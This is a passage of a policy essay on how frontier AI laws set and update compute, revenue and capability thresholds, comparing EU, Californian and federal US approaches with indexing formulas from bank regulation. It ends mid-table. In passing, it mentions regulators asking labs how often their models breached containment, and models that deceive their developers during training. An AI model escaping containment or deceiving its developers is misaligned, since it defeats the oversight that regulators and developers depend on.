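In February 2026 an internal Commission note set priorities for the year's secondary legislation under the Act. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the top priority was an act on enforcement procedure, including fines, which was needed to make the rules enforceable by August. A review of the compute threshold was a lower priority, and the criteria for systemic risk were among the items to set aside.

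Two months later the Commission had still not committed to an update. By then experts and governments had asked for one, and companies were about to release tens of models above the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Bertuzzi saw a conflict between keeping the rules adaptable and keeping them predictable. Developers had spent a year preparing to comply with one number, and changing it just before enforcement would have disrupted some of their plans, although raising it would mostly have released companies from duties. In June the AI Office published answers to common questions, including how the threshold relates to systemic risk.

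Parliament and the Council then had a chance to change the number themselves. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which they adopted on 8 July 2026, amended dozens of provisions of the AI Act and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but it left Article 51 and its threshold unchanged. The Omnibus also restated the terms for delegated acts in Article 97 and kept Article 51(3), which lets the Commission change the number, on the list of powers.

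No later act appears to have changed it either. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce duties that depend on a threshold its spokesperson had said should change. It has concentrated on incidents, asking OpenAI and Anthropic how often their models had breached containment and what the companies had changed as a result. The published accounts of the November meetings of the Scientific Panel and the AI Board, where member states advise on the Act, don't mention the threshold. The Board did review recent technical developments, including the automation of AI research (European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026)).

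About a year and a half after its spokesperson accepted that the threshold should change, the Commission has not changed it. The procedure explains little of the delay, because it takes five months if nobody objects and eight if Parliament or the Council asks for more time. Most of the delay came before the procedure began, while the Commission decided what to do.

There are several plausible reasons. The evidence pointed in both directions, and a small staff was building an enforcement system from scratch. The Commission was also under pressure from the Trump administration, which treats EU digital rules as attacks on American companies. Raising the number might look like a concession, and lowering it would invite retaliation. The Commission also proposes EU laws and negotiates trade, so it is not as removed from politics as a specialist agency would be.

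Supporters of this power could reply that two years is a short record, and that officials were right to enforce the rules for a while before changing them. That is a fair defence, but it weakens the claim that regulators are valuable because they act fast.

### Two American attempts

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each regulation before it took effect. Some critics complained that the bill had no way to update its threshold, but the version that the legislature passed included this process. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

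If the agency missed its deadline, the bill's original thresholds would stay in force until the agency adopted a regulation. These were 10^26 operations for a new model and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning an existing one. The law would always have a threshold, but an agency that did nothing would leave the old one in place, as the Commission has in the EU.

The agency could change the number of operations but not the cost test, which required a new model to cost more than $100 million to train, adjusted for inflation. At the prices that Heim and Koessler estimated, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Lowering the compute number below 10^26 would have covered no extra models at those prices, because any model trained with fewer operations than that would have cost less than $100 million. Higher cloud prices would have given the agency some room to cover more models. But computing gets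 cheaper each year, and at half the price $100 million would buy almost 2.9 × 10^26 operations. The agency could have made the law cover fewer models by raising the compute number, but could have done little to bring in small, efficient ones.

In his veto, Newsom objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, not to its update clause. Even so, lawmakers left the power to update the threshold out of SB 53 a year later.

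Similarly, Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions that would require a company to report a powerful model or large computing cluster to the federal government, and to update them regularly. Until the department did so, the threshold for most models was 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was lower, at 10^23, because the order's drafters were worried about biological weapons.

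In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have kept the 10^26 threshold for models but changed the definition of a large computing cluster. The minimum speed of the connections between machines would have risen from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The proposal took more than ten months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never made the rule final.

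No statute required the threshold in Biden's order or any update to it. The order relied on an older law, the Defense Production Act, for the power to demand reports, and the next president could cancel it with a signature. ARI's proposal would avoid that weakness by having Congress write the agency's power into law. A new administration could still leave the power unused, or raise the number until hardly any company was covered, but it would have to follow the rule-making procedure and defend its reasons in court.

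### What American courts allow

An American agency cannot assume it may correct a number just because the number has started to produce absurd results. The Supreme Court dealt with such a case in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014).

The Clean Air Act requires permits for large sources of pollution. Congress fixed the thresholds in the law, generally at 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, with ordinary pollutants such as soot in mind. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then concluded that greenhouse gases counted too. Buildings and factories emit far more carbon dioxide than ordinary pollutants, so schools, blocks of flats and shops would have passed the thresholds. The EPA estimated that applications for construction permits would rise from about 800 to nearly 82,000 a year, and the number of sources needing operating permits from under 15,000 to about 6.1 million.

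To avoid this, the EPA issued a rule that raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons, 400 times the statute's 250. Five of the nine justices held that it had no power to do so. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an agency may not rewrite "unambiguous statutory terms" to suit its policy goals. He reasoned that the EPA's difficulty in running the programme showed that it had misread the law when it decided that greenhouse gases alone could trigger a permit.

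A frontier AI law could go wrong in the same way. A federal statute might cover every model above 10^26 operations and give the Commerce Department only a general power to carry it out. If hundreds of models, including the supermarket's, exceeded that threshold by 2030, a department with 40 staff might want to raise it to 10^28. After *Utility Air*, any company or advocacy group with a right to sue could probably get that change struck down. The department could decide not to enforce the law against harmless models, but their developers would still be breaking it if they didn't comply.

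An express grant of power solves the problem because the agency is then following the statute when it changes the number. Congress could define a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations "or such other amount as the Secretary sets by rule". SB 1047 similarly covered models above a quantity of computing power "determined by the Government Operations Agency". Even in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), which told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, the Supreme Court recognised that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term.

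Congress would also have to tell the agency what the number is for. The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, and the Supreme Court lets Congress delegate that power if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is lenient, and in 2025 the Court used it to uphold a programme in which the Federal Communications Commission sets the amount that telephone companies pay to subsidise service. An instruction to keep the threshold at the level of the most capable models, or at the level where models pose a catastrophic risk, would very likely pass.

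The US could not copy the EU's veto, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel an executive branch decision. To overturn an agency's rule, Congress now has to pass a resolution in both houses and send it to the president, who is unlikely to sign a resolution against their own administration's rule. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house. In practice Congress would have far less control over a new threshold than Parliament or the Council has in the EU, unless it set limits in advance, for example by forbidding the agency to change the threshold more than tenfold in a single year.

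## The view that the number should move by formula

Congress could also index the threshold, which means updating it by a formula that leaves the agency nothing to decide. The statute would set a starting number, name a published figure such as an inflation rate, and fix the calculation that links the two. Officials would apply it on a set date, as they already do each year for the US thresholds for reporting large mergers.

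### What a formula avoids

The main appeal of a formula is that it keeps updating the number even if lawmakers and regulators do nothing. Without one, the old number stays in force if California's legislature ignores its yearly report or the European Commission keeps deliberating over 10^25. Anyone who wants to stop the formula from changing the number has to pass a law or write a new rule.

Bank regulation has both fixed numbers and numbers that move by formula. In 2015 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, fixed a set of multipliers that help determine how much extra capital some big banks must hold, and said it would re-evaluate them periodically. They were still the same in March 2026, according to its proposal to change them, *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026). Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that some of the central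 bank's dollar thresholds had not changed in four decades, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The same day, EconoTimes reported that a threshold in consumer credit rules would rise from $73,400 to $76,300 in January, an increase nobody had to campaign for because the threshold follows an inflation index.

A formula also removes the usual occasion for lobbying. When a regulator or legislature revises a number, the firms with the most at stake comment on the draft and try to persuade officials. In a year when the number simply follows an index, they have no decision to influence. They can also plan ahead, because anyone can look up the index and estimate the next number.

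All this depends on finding a published figure that moves with whatever the law cares about and that no regulated company controls.

### Consumer prices

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at American banks, adopted a price formula in November 2025. Many of its rules apply only to banks above a certain size in dollars, so inflation alone can push a bank over the line. The FDIC's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* sets out the method:

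- The index is CPI-W, a government measure of the prices that urban wage earners and clerical workers pay.
- Every two years, starting on 1 October 2027, the FDIC raises its thresholds by the cumulative change in the index.
- If the index has risen by more than 8% since the last adjustment, the FDIC doesn't wait for the second year.
- Thresholds don't fall when prices fall, but the next increase takes the fall into account.
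- The FDIC generally rounds to two significant digits. It always calculates from the original baseline, so rounding errors don't build up.

It will announce each new number without asking for public comment.

A formula like this would suit the $500 million revenue threshold in California, New York and Illinois. At 3% inflation, $500 million becomes about $672 million after ten years (500 × 1.03^10). Under the FDIC's method, the threshold would rise in steps, reaching $530 million after two years and $670 million after ten. If prices rose 10% in a single year, it would go straight to $550 million. A company whose revenue only kept pace with prices could still cross the threshold between adjustments. If it started with $495 million, it would reach about $510 million after one year, while the threshold was still $500 million. It would fall below the threshold again a year later, when the threshold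 rose to $530 million.

Adjusting for inflation isn't useful for a training compute threshold, because operations don't lose value as money does. Raising a threshold of 10^26 operations by 3% a year would bring it to 1.34 × 10^26 after ten years. At their recent rate of growth, training runs increase by the same proportion in under three months.

The FDIC also reset its thresholds before it began adjusting them by formula. It raised most of them to catch up with past inflation, but it raised some of its audit thresholds by more. The size at which a bank must have an assessment of its internal financial controls went from $1 billion to $5 billion, while thirty years of inflation would have taken it only to about $2.1 billion. The FDIC justified the audit thresholds partly by the risk that banks of different sizes pose to its insurance fund. A separate increase, from $500 million to $1 billion,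 exempted 778 banks from the audit rules altogether. These one-off decisions changed who had to comply far more than the next few inflation adjustments will.

### The size of the economy

Over three decades CPI-W rose by 111%, while nominal gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces at current prices, rose by 299%. A $500 million threshold from thirty years ago would now be about $1.06 billion if it had followed CPI-W and about $2 billion if it had followed GDP.

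Bowman (2026), in *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, recommended a formula based on GDP. In this view, a bank that grows steadily, keeps the same business and takes no new risks shouldn't face stricter rules just because the economy has grown around it. The Federal Reserve's March proposal applies the idea to the eight US banks that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. Regulators score each bank by multiplying figures such as its size and complexity by multipliers fixed in 2015, and a bank with a higher score must hold more capital. Under the proposal, the multipliers would shrink each year in proportion to growth in a three-year average of nominal GDP, so a bank whose figures grew at the same pace would keep the same score. If the average fell, the multipliers would stay the same, so that a recession would not raise the banks' capital requirements.

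The FDIC considered tying its thresholds to GDP but rejected the idea. GDP swings with the business cycle, and statisticians often revise it after publication. More importantly, many FDIC rules target banks of a certain size, whatever the size of the economy. If banks and the economy both grow quickly in real terms, the banks are bigger, and the FDIC thinks the rules should treat them that way.

The same question arises for SB 53. Its revenue test is meant to identify well-resourced developers. If that means companies with enough money to pay for safety staff and outside evaluators, prices are the better guide, because those costs don't depend much on the size of the economy. If it means companies that are large compared with others, GDP or the industry's own revenue would be better. The FDIC also considered indexing to the banking industry's assets, but worried that a few very large banks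 would drive the figure. That problem would be worse in AI, where a handful of companies earn most of the revenue and their growth could lift the threshold above everyone else.

### Population

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Legislators chose that number because it was about a tenth of the EU's population. Under Article 33, the Commission must adjust it whenever the population has risen or fallen by at least 5% since 2020 or since the last adjustment (Prighter, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The new number is 10% of the population at that time, rounded to the nearest million (legalblog.ie, *Large Platforms & Engines*).

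About 447 million people lived in the EU in 2020. If the population grew to 470 million, the threshold would rise to 47 million, and if it fell to 424 million, the threshold would fall to 42 million. The population has changed by less than 1% since 2020, so the threshold is still 45 million. This formula keeps the threshold at a roughly constant share of the public, which makes sense for a law about the spread of illegal content and its effect on society. It makes less sense for catastrophic risks from AI, since a model could help someone make a pathogen even if it had far fewer than 45 million users.

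The Commission makes this change by delegated act, as it would for the AI Act's 10^25 threshold, but here its duty to act depends on a population statistic rather than its own judgement. A government suing the Commission for failing to act could prove its case with published population figures.

The platform rules also soften the effect of crossing the threshold. Platforms update their user numbers at least every six months, but a newly designated service gets four months to comply, and the European Commission removes the designation only after the service has spent a full year below 45 million users. A company near the threshold therefore doesn't gain and lose the designation every few months.

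### The largest training run

For compute, the closest equivalent is a relative threshold, set as a fraction of the largest training run known at the time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, examine this design, which they call a "frontier-connected threshold". In their example, a regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period, and any model trained during that period with at least a tenth as much compute would face extra reporting duties.

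In 2023, the largest run was Google's Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations, so the formula would have set the threshold at a tenth of that, 5 × 10^24. Eleven models released that year were at or above that level, while only four models had passed 10^25. There is no official figure for the largest run today, but the paper's median forecast is that two models will exceed 10^27 by the end of 2026. If the larger of them used 2 × 10^27, the threshold would be 2 × 10^26, twice California's and twenty times the EU's. By 2030, even if the largest run had only reached 10^28, the threshold would be 10^27, well above the supermarket group's 1.5 × 10^26 model. The forty-person laboratory company would be even further below that threshold than it is below the existing ones. Whether a law should exempt such companies depends on whether thresholds should rise at all.

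What the formula is supposed to keep constant is the number of models a regulator has to deal with. These are the median forecasts:

| Year | Models above 10^25, total by year's end | Models above 10^26, total by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

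The totals for the fixed thresholds include older models, so it is fairer to compare only new ones. In 2028, roughly 48 new models would pass 10^25 and 34 would pass 10^26, against 15 under the relative threshold. Having only 15 new models would make a large difference to the Commission's unit of 36 people, and it is close to the ten or twenty models that Erben and colleagues want the EU's threshold to cover.

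The stable count deserves some suspicion, though, because it follows largely from Kumar and Manning's assumptions. They project the total compute the industry will use and divide it among models of different sizes in the proportions of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest took around 90% of training compute. They also assume that the largest run takes a share of the total from the same range every year. If the whole distribution grows but keeps its shape, the number of models near the top hardly changes. By their own count, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was less stable in the past, at 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Their 90% interval for 2028 runs from 7 to 35.

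The count would also rise if the largest training run stopped growing, because other developers would catch up and the law would cover more of them. Their estimate for 2024 is 31 models, about twice their forecasts for later years. They took OpenAI's GPT-4o as the largest model of 2024, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, fewer than Gemini Ultra used the year before. A higher count could be a good result, since more companies would be at the frontier, but a regulator that had hired staff for fifteen models a year would be short of people.

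### The best open model

A formula can also tie the threshold to the capability of publicly available models. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical settings that training produces, so anyone can download and run these open models. Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they own or rent. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule restricting the export of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. As open models improved, more closed models would have become exempt without anyone changing the number. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, so there is no record of how the exemption would have worked.

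The reasoning is strong for an export rule. If a foreign government can download a better model for free, stopping a company from sending it a worse one protects nothing. The reasoning applies less well to laws like SB 53, which also deal with accidents and misuse. If someone publishes an open model that gives expert-level help with pathogens, closed models of the same ability become less unusual but no safer, and the state might still want to hear about incidents involving them.

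This formula would also give much power to whoever publishes the best open model. A company could release a strong model to exempt its closed products, and those of its competitors, from the rule. Nobody can recall published weights, so the exemption could only grow. Regulators would also need a way to decide which of two models is stronger. Compute is easy to compare but can mislead, as DeepSeek's results showed. Comparing test scores requires the judgement that a formula is supposed to avoid.

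### Who knows the size of the largest run

The US government publishes CPI-W every month, but nobody publishes an official figure for the largest training run, and developers often keep their compute secret. Kumar and Manning had to rely on a public database with estimates for about 450 notable models. Writing in April 2025, they left 2024 out when they fitted their forecast because the database lags behind releases by several months. A legal duty would be hard to defend in court if it rested on an outside estimate that might change next month.

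A regulator could collect the figures itself. The EU is well placed to do this because its AI Office has the power to demand information. But publishing the threshold would reveal the confidential figure behind it. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest run and the regulator announces 2 × 10^26, every competitor can work out that the largest run was 2 × 10^27.

Rounding the threshold down to a power of ten would help. It would stay at 10^26 while the largest run was between 10^27 and 10^28, then jump to 10^27. The FDIC considered a similar scheme, in which a threshold moves only when it reaches a preset milestone. Some banks liked it because they would know every future amount in advance. The FDIC rejected it partly because nobody would know when the next jump was coming. That uncertainty would matter more in AI, because each jump would remove many developers from coverage at once.

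### One company's run and everybody else's duties

Under a relative threshold, a company's duties can change because of something a competitor did. Suppose the largest run is 2 × 10^27 operations, which puts the threshold at 2 × 10^26, and a developer has a model at 5 × 10^26. Then another lab trains a model with 10^28 operations. The threshold rises to 10^27, and the developer's next model of the same size is exempt, although it is as capable and as dangerous as the last one. The lab with the largest run benefits too, because its mid-sized models drop below the threshold. The threshold would rise in the same way if a lab overstated the size of its run, so the regulator would have to verify the figure.

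The Federal Reserve faced this problem in 2015. Its existing scoring method divided each bank's figures by the total for a group of large banks around the world, so a bank's score depended partly on what foreign banks did. The Federal Reserve added a second method with fixed multipliers so that a bank's score would depend only on its own figures, which it could plan for. But the fixed multipliers became outdated. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the eight banks' combined scores rose 18% under the fixed method and fell 3% under the relative one. Indexing to GDP is a compromise, because GDP changes over time but no bank controls it.

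An AI law could compromise in a similar way by tying its threshold to the third-largest developer's biggest training run, which no company can change alone unless it is already close to third place. Or it could tie the threshold to the total compute the industry uses for AI, which Kumar and Manning expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. Any one company would have less effect on that total, but it is even harder to measure.

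Developers can partly predict whether a relative threshold will cover them, although critics often say they cannot. The largest run to date can grow but cannot shrink, so the threshold only rises unless a regulator corrects an estimate. A company planning a run below today's threshold can be sure of staying below it. A company planning a run slightly above it has to prepare for duties that may no longer apply when the run finishes, which costs money but exposes nobody to a surprise penalty. By contrast, Senator Becker's bill for the five fastest-moving labs could suddenly cover the sixth because one of the five had slowed down. Developers would still be uncertain about when their duties end, so the rule would have to say whether a model released under an old threshold keeps them. The one-year wait in the Digital Services Act might be a reasonable precedent.

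### Choosing the index

A formula removes lobbying over each revision but makes the choice of formula matter much more. The FDIC received over 100 comments on its proposal, mostly from community banks. Several commenters asked for GDP or industry growth instead of CPI-W, and many of them noted that this would produce higher thresholds. One wanted increases above inflation. The analysis *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* found that the proposal would move five banks out of one of the stricter categories of regulation.

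Regulators disagree about which index to use. The Federal Reserve's March proposal on the eight systemically important banks used GDP, while other bank capital proposals released at the same time used CPI-W, a price index for wage earners and clerical workers. In a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Governor Christopher Waller said he could not see why such an index should decide how large a bank is relative to the US economy. By then French Hill, chair of the House Financial Services Committee, and Representative Andy Barr had proposed a package that would index bank thresholds to nominal GDP, according to Banking Dive. Senator Katie Britt followed with an indexing bill in September (Williams, 2026, *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*). The Federal Reserve is now drafting a five-year indexing mechanism for thresholds in rules that it alone administers.

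People who agree on the index can still disagree on the starting date. In *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for big banks, accepts GDP but wants the adjustment to count growth since 2012. The eight banks' extra capital requirement averages 2.7%. The Federal Reserve's plan would cut that to 2.3%, and the Forum's to 1.7%.

The stakes are higher in AI because the figures a formula could follow grow at very different rates. Over three years, a threshold of 10^26 would rise to about 1.1 × 10^26 if it followed prices at 3% a year, and to almost 7 × 10^27 if it followed total AI compute at 4.1-fold a year. A company with a model at 10^27 would be regulated under the price formula and exempt under the compute formula. Developers would know this while the bill was in committee, so they would have good reason to focus their efforts there.

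Some of the FDIC's commenters worried instead that indexing would perpetuate arbitrary choices, because nobody would go back to ask why the original number was chosen. This concern applies with some force to 10^26, since a formula would carry the drafters' guess from 2023 forward indefinitely and make it look more scientific with each change. EU legislators guarded against this in the Digital Services Act by adding an early review clause to the formula. The European Commission (2025) reported under that clause in November 2025, assessing the designation procedure and the range of services that the threshold covers.

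## The view that the law should measure something other than training compute

Using a formula to keep the 10^26 threshold in step with the industry assumes that training compute is still the right thing to measure. Some critics reject that assumption. They argue that a measure that needs constant correction isn't closely enough connected to the danger lawmakers care about, so each new threshold will start to become outdated as soon as it takes effect. They would rather measure how much a developer spends, how a model performs in tests or how many people use it, or let officials judge each model separately.

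### The objection to compute

Governor Newsom raised this objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes him asking "whether we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors", meaning a model's cost and the number of computations used to develop it. He also complained that the bill did not consider whether people would use a system in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

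Two months earlier, Hooker (2024) had made the technical case in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker asks whether a model's risks change at any particular quantity of compute, and concludes that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to track. If governments keep compute thresholds anyway, Hooker wants them to adjust the thresholds to the models released each year and use them alongside other signs of risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) also argues that more training compute doesn't necessarily mean more risk. Cohere develops AI models and Hooker ran its research lab at the time, so the two papers should be treated as a single source with an interest in the outcome.

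Events soon supported this view. The month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which gained its ability more from reinforcement learning and from working through a problem for longer than from a bigger pretraining run. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Caputo (2025) explains that when developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, a regulator could see who was buying the chips and roughly predict what they would produce. Evidence that this period was ending weakened the rules that depended on it.

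Ball and Ramakrishnan add that lawyers will struggle to define training compute. Developers train models on text that other models generated, so a law has to specify whether the operations used to generate it count. It also has to specify how to count training runs that crash and restart, and how to treat models that might one day keep learning after release. Two states with the same threshold could decide these questions differently, and a developer near the threshold could choose whichever accounting kept it below. Part of this critique is weaker against the laws now in effect, because Ball and Ramakrishnan use "training compute" to mean only pretraining, while California and the EU also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

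Even so, Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, with the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations. He probably did so partly because SB 53 requires much less of developers whose models cross it. SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and let the attorney general sue them for damages, whereas SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

### What a developer spends

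Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, want the law to cover companies instead of models. Their sample text would regulate anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration.

They expect this threshold to need changing "much less frequently" than one based on models, because the leading companies change more slowly than their products and legislators can follow company budgets without technical training. Regulating the company would also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems, a foreign government stealing a valuable algorithm, or a developer setting hundreds of small models to work together. Regulators also wouldn't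 need to decide when an altered model becomes a new one, since the company could report regularly on all of its models.

The change would exempt the supermarket group, which SB 53 covers, unless the group also ran a very large research programme. Its training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would cost about $105 million at the prices that Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, and much less by 2030. The forty-person laboratory company would spend around $4 million on its run, so it would escape this threshold as easily as it escapes the existing ones.

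Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest companies may not be adequate, and that they have no very good answer for smaller ones. They are less worried that a company would split its research budget among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion, because banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one.

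They give no figures to support the claim about less frequent changes, and rough arithmetic suggests a modest gain. Spending on training grows more slowly than compute because each operation gets cheaper. If the compute used in the largest runs grows 4.5-fold a year while the price of an operation falls by 30%, the cost of those runs roughly triples each year (4.5 × 0.7 ≈ 3.2). Compute then grows tenfold in about eighteen months, and cost does so in about two years. A company's whole research budget includes salaries and may grow more slowly than the cost of its largest runs, but a developer that spends $130 million and doubles its budget every year would still pass $1 billion in three years.

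Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, which is the slowest estimate in *The Closing Window*, an ability that takes $1 billion of computing to reach today would take about $111 million in two years, even if computing didn't get any cheaper. A spending threshold can therefore keep identifying the biggest developers for some time, but it is no better than a compute threshold at tracking a fixed level of danger.

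#### Revenue

Revenue is easier to look up than research spending. The venture capital firm a16z recommends revenue thresholds in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, arguing that other thresholds fall behind the technology or are too hard to calculate. The AI start-ups it invests in would benefit from this change.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal from June 2026, also relies on revenue. Its main duties, including a public safety framework and independent audits, would apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also adds a revenue threshold for ordinary "frontier developers," a group that California defines by compute alone.

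A revenue threshold can miss a laboratory that raises billions from investors and builds a very capable model before it sells anything. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for a federal law, avoids this by covering developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI still wants a regulator to review the compute figure on a fixed cycle. Combining two measures leaves out some companies that a single measure would wrongly cover, but lawmakers then have to keep two numbers up to date.

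### What a model can do in tests

Testing for dangerous abilities comes closest to what Newsom asked for in 2024, and the federal government now does a version of it. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has no compute threshold. It requires security agencies to develop and maintain classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and the order creates no licensing requirement.

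A test like this could reach the forty-person company, if it covered biology and the company submitted its model. It would also leave out the supermarket group, at least while the group's model scored below the pass mark.

Public tests go out of date quickly, however. When David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in November 2023, their best GPT-4 set-up answered 39% correctly and experts in each field answered 65%. Within ten months, o1 overtook the experts. A law that applied to models scoring above human experts would have covered none in 2023 and more with almost every major release after that. Once every good model passes, someone has to write harder questions or raise the pass mark. Questions can also leak into training data. Developers can also improve a finished model's performance, so an old result may understate what it can do.

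Classified tests should leak less, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are current. The White House finalised the testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside government can catch a mistake. It recommends bringing in independent research centres that already hold defence contracts and take no money from the developers they would assess. ARI wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. If so, the system is less voluntary than the order's wording suggests.

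Ball and Ramakrishnan give a different reason for not making test results the trigger. If a bad result brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to look for bad results. Governments depend on developers' own research to learn about these dangers, and encouraging more of that research is one of the main purposes of a frontier AI law. Dangerous behaviour may also appear during training, before anyone can test the finished model.

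ARI tries to keep the advantages of testing without this problem. Under its proposal, the law would cover developers based on their compute and spending, and each developer's safety framework would have to set out the test results at which it must act. ARI wants the regulator to adopt "in time" a definition of a frontier model based on capabilities, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It doesn't set a date.

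### Who uses it, and for what

A law could instead cover models with many users, as the EU's Digital Services Act covers large platforms. But nobody can count users until after release, which Transformer considers too late for catastrophic risks. A model that a developer uses only internally has no outside users, and ARI cites evidence that models can reach dangerous levels of ability inside a company before the public gets access. The threshold would also need revising, because ordinary models may reach the user count of today's leading models once most businesses use AI.

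Some bills regulate particular uses of AI instead of setting a size threshold for models. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required developers and companies using AI to write risk plans wherever the AI could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill might have covered even a small firm advertising a vacancy on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. With this approach, lawmakers would have no compute figure to revise, but they would have to foresee the dangerous uses of a general-purpose technology and amend the law when they missed one. Such a law also does little about a model that deceives its developer during training.

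Designation model by model, which the EU allows as a back-up, needs no number but depends on officials noticing each model.

### The first-filter reply

Most defenders of compute thresholds, like Heim and Koessler, want to use compute only as a first filter. Regulators would test every model above the threshold and restrict only those that turned out to be dangerous. Transformer made this case a month after Newsom's veto, arguing that without some such filter, developers would have to run thousands of expensive tests on models that nobody expects to be dangerous, which start-ups would find hardest to afford.

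Developers can also calculate compute before training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, part of the research institute's proposal for international limits on AI training, points out that this makes them less likely to exceed a compute threshold by accident than a capability threshold. Research budgets also exist before training starts, but test scores and user numbers don't.

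In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an earlier post on Hyperdimensional, Ball objects that a threshold gives developers a reason to use less compute. Heim and Koessler expected that doing so would make developers' models less capable. Ball answers that researchers publish more efficient methods every week, many of them free to use, so a developer may be able to stay under the threshold without losing much capability.

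The filter also misses the forty-person company, because regulators would never test its model. Transformer suggests extending the rules to any model with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold, but admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". To find out whether the extended rules covered its model, the company would need to run the tests that the filter was supposed to spare it.

The reply supports using training compute as the measure, but not any particular threshold. Transformer itself proposes that regulators raise the threshold whenever tests at one level find nothing dangerous, so a good filter needs regular revision.

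### California's comparison

The working group that Newsom set up after the veto published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The report compares thresholds based on the developer, the cost of the model, the model's performance and its effects after release. It advises against general measures of company size, such as the number of employees. Among measures of cost it prefers compute, but for most purposes it recommends combining compute with another measure. It finds test results and observed effects promising but hard to use in practice. Above all, it recommends choosing a threshold that suits the policy's goal and letting lawmakers replace the measure as well as update the number.

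In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett (2025) asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements. They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about what role training compute should play.

### How much revision would remain

Each alternative changes which of the two errors is more likely, and each leaves something to update:

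| Measure | Supermarket group in 2030 | Forty-person laboratory company | What still needs updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Exempt | Exempt | The dollar figure, and what counts as AI research |
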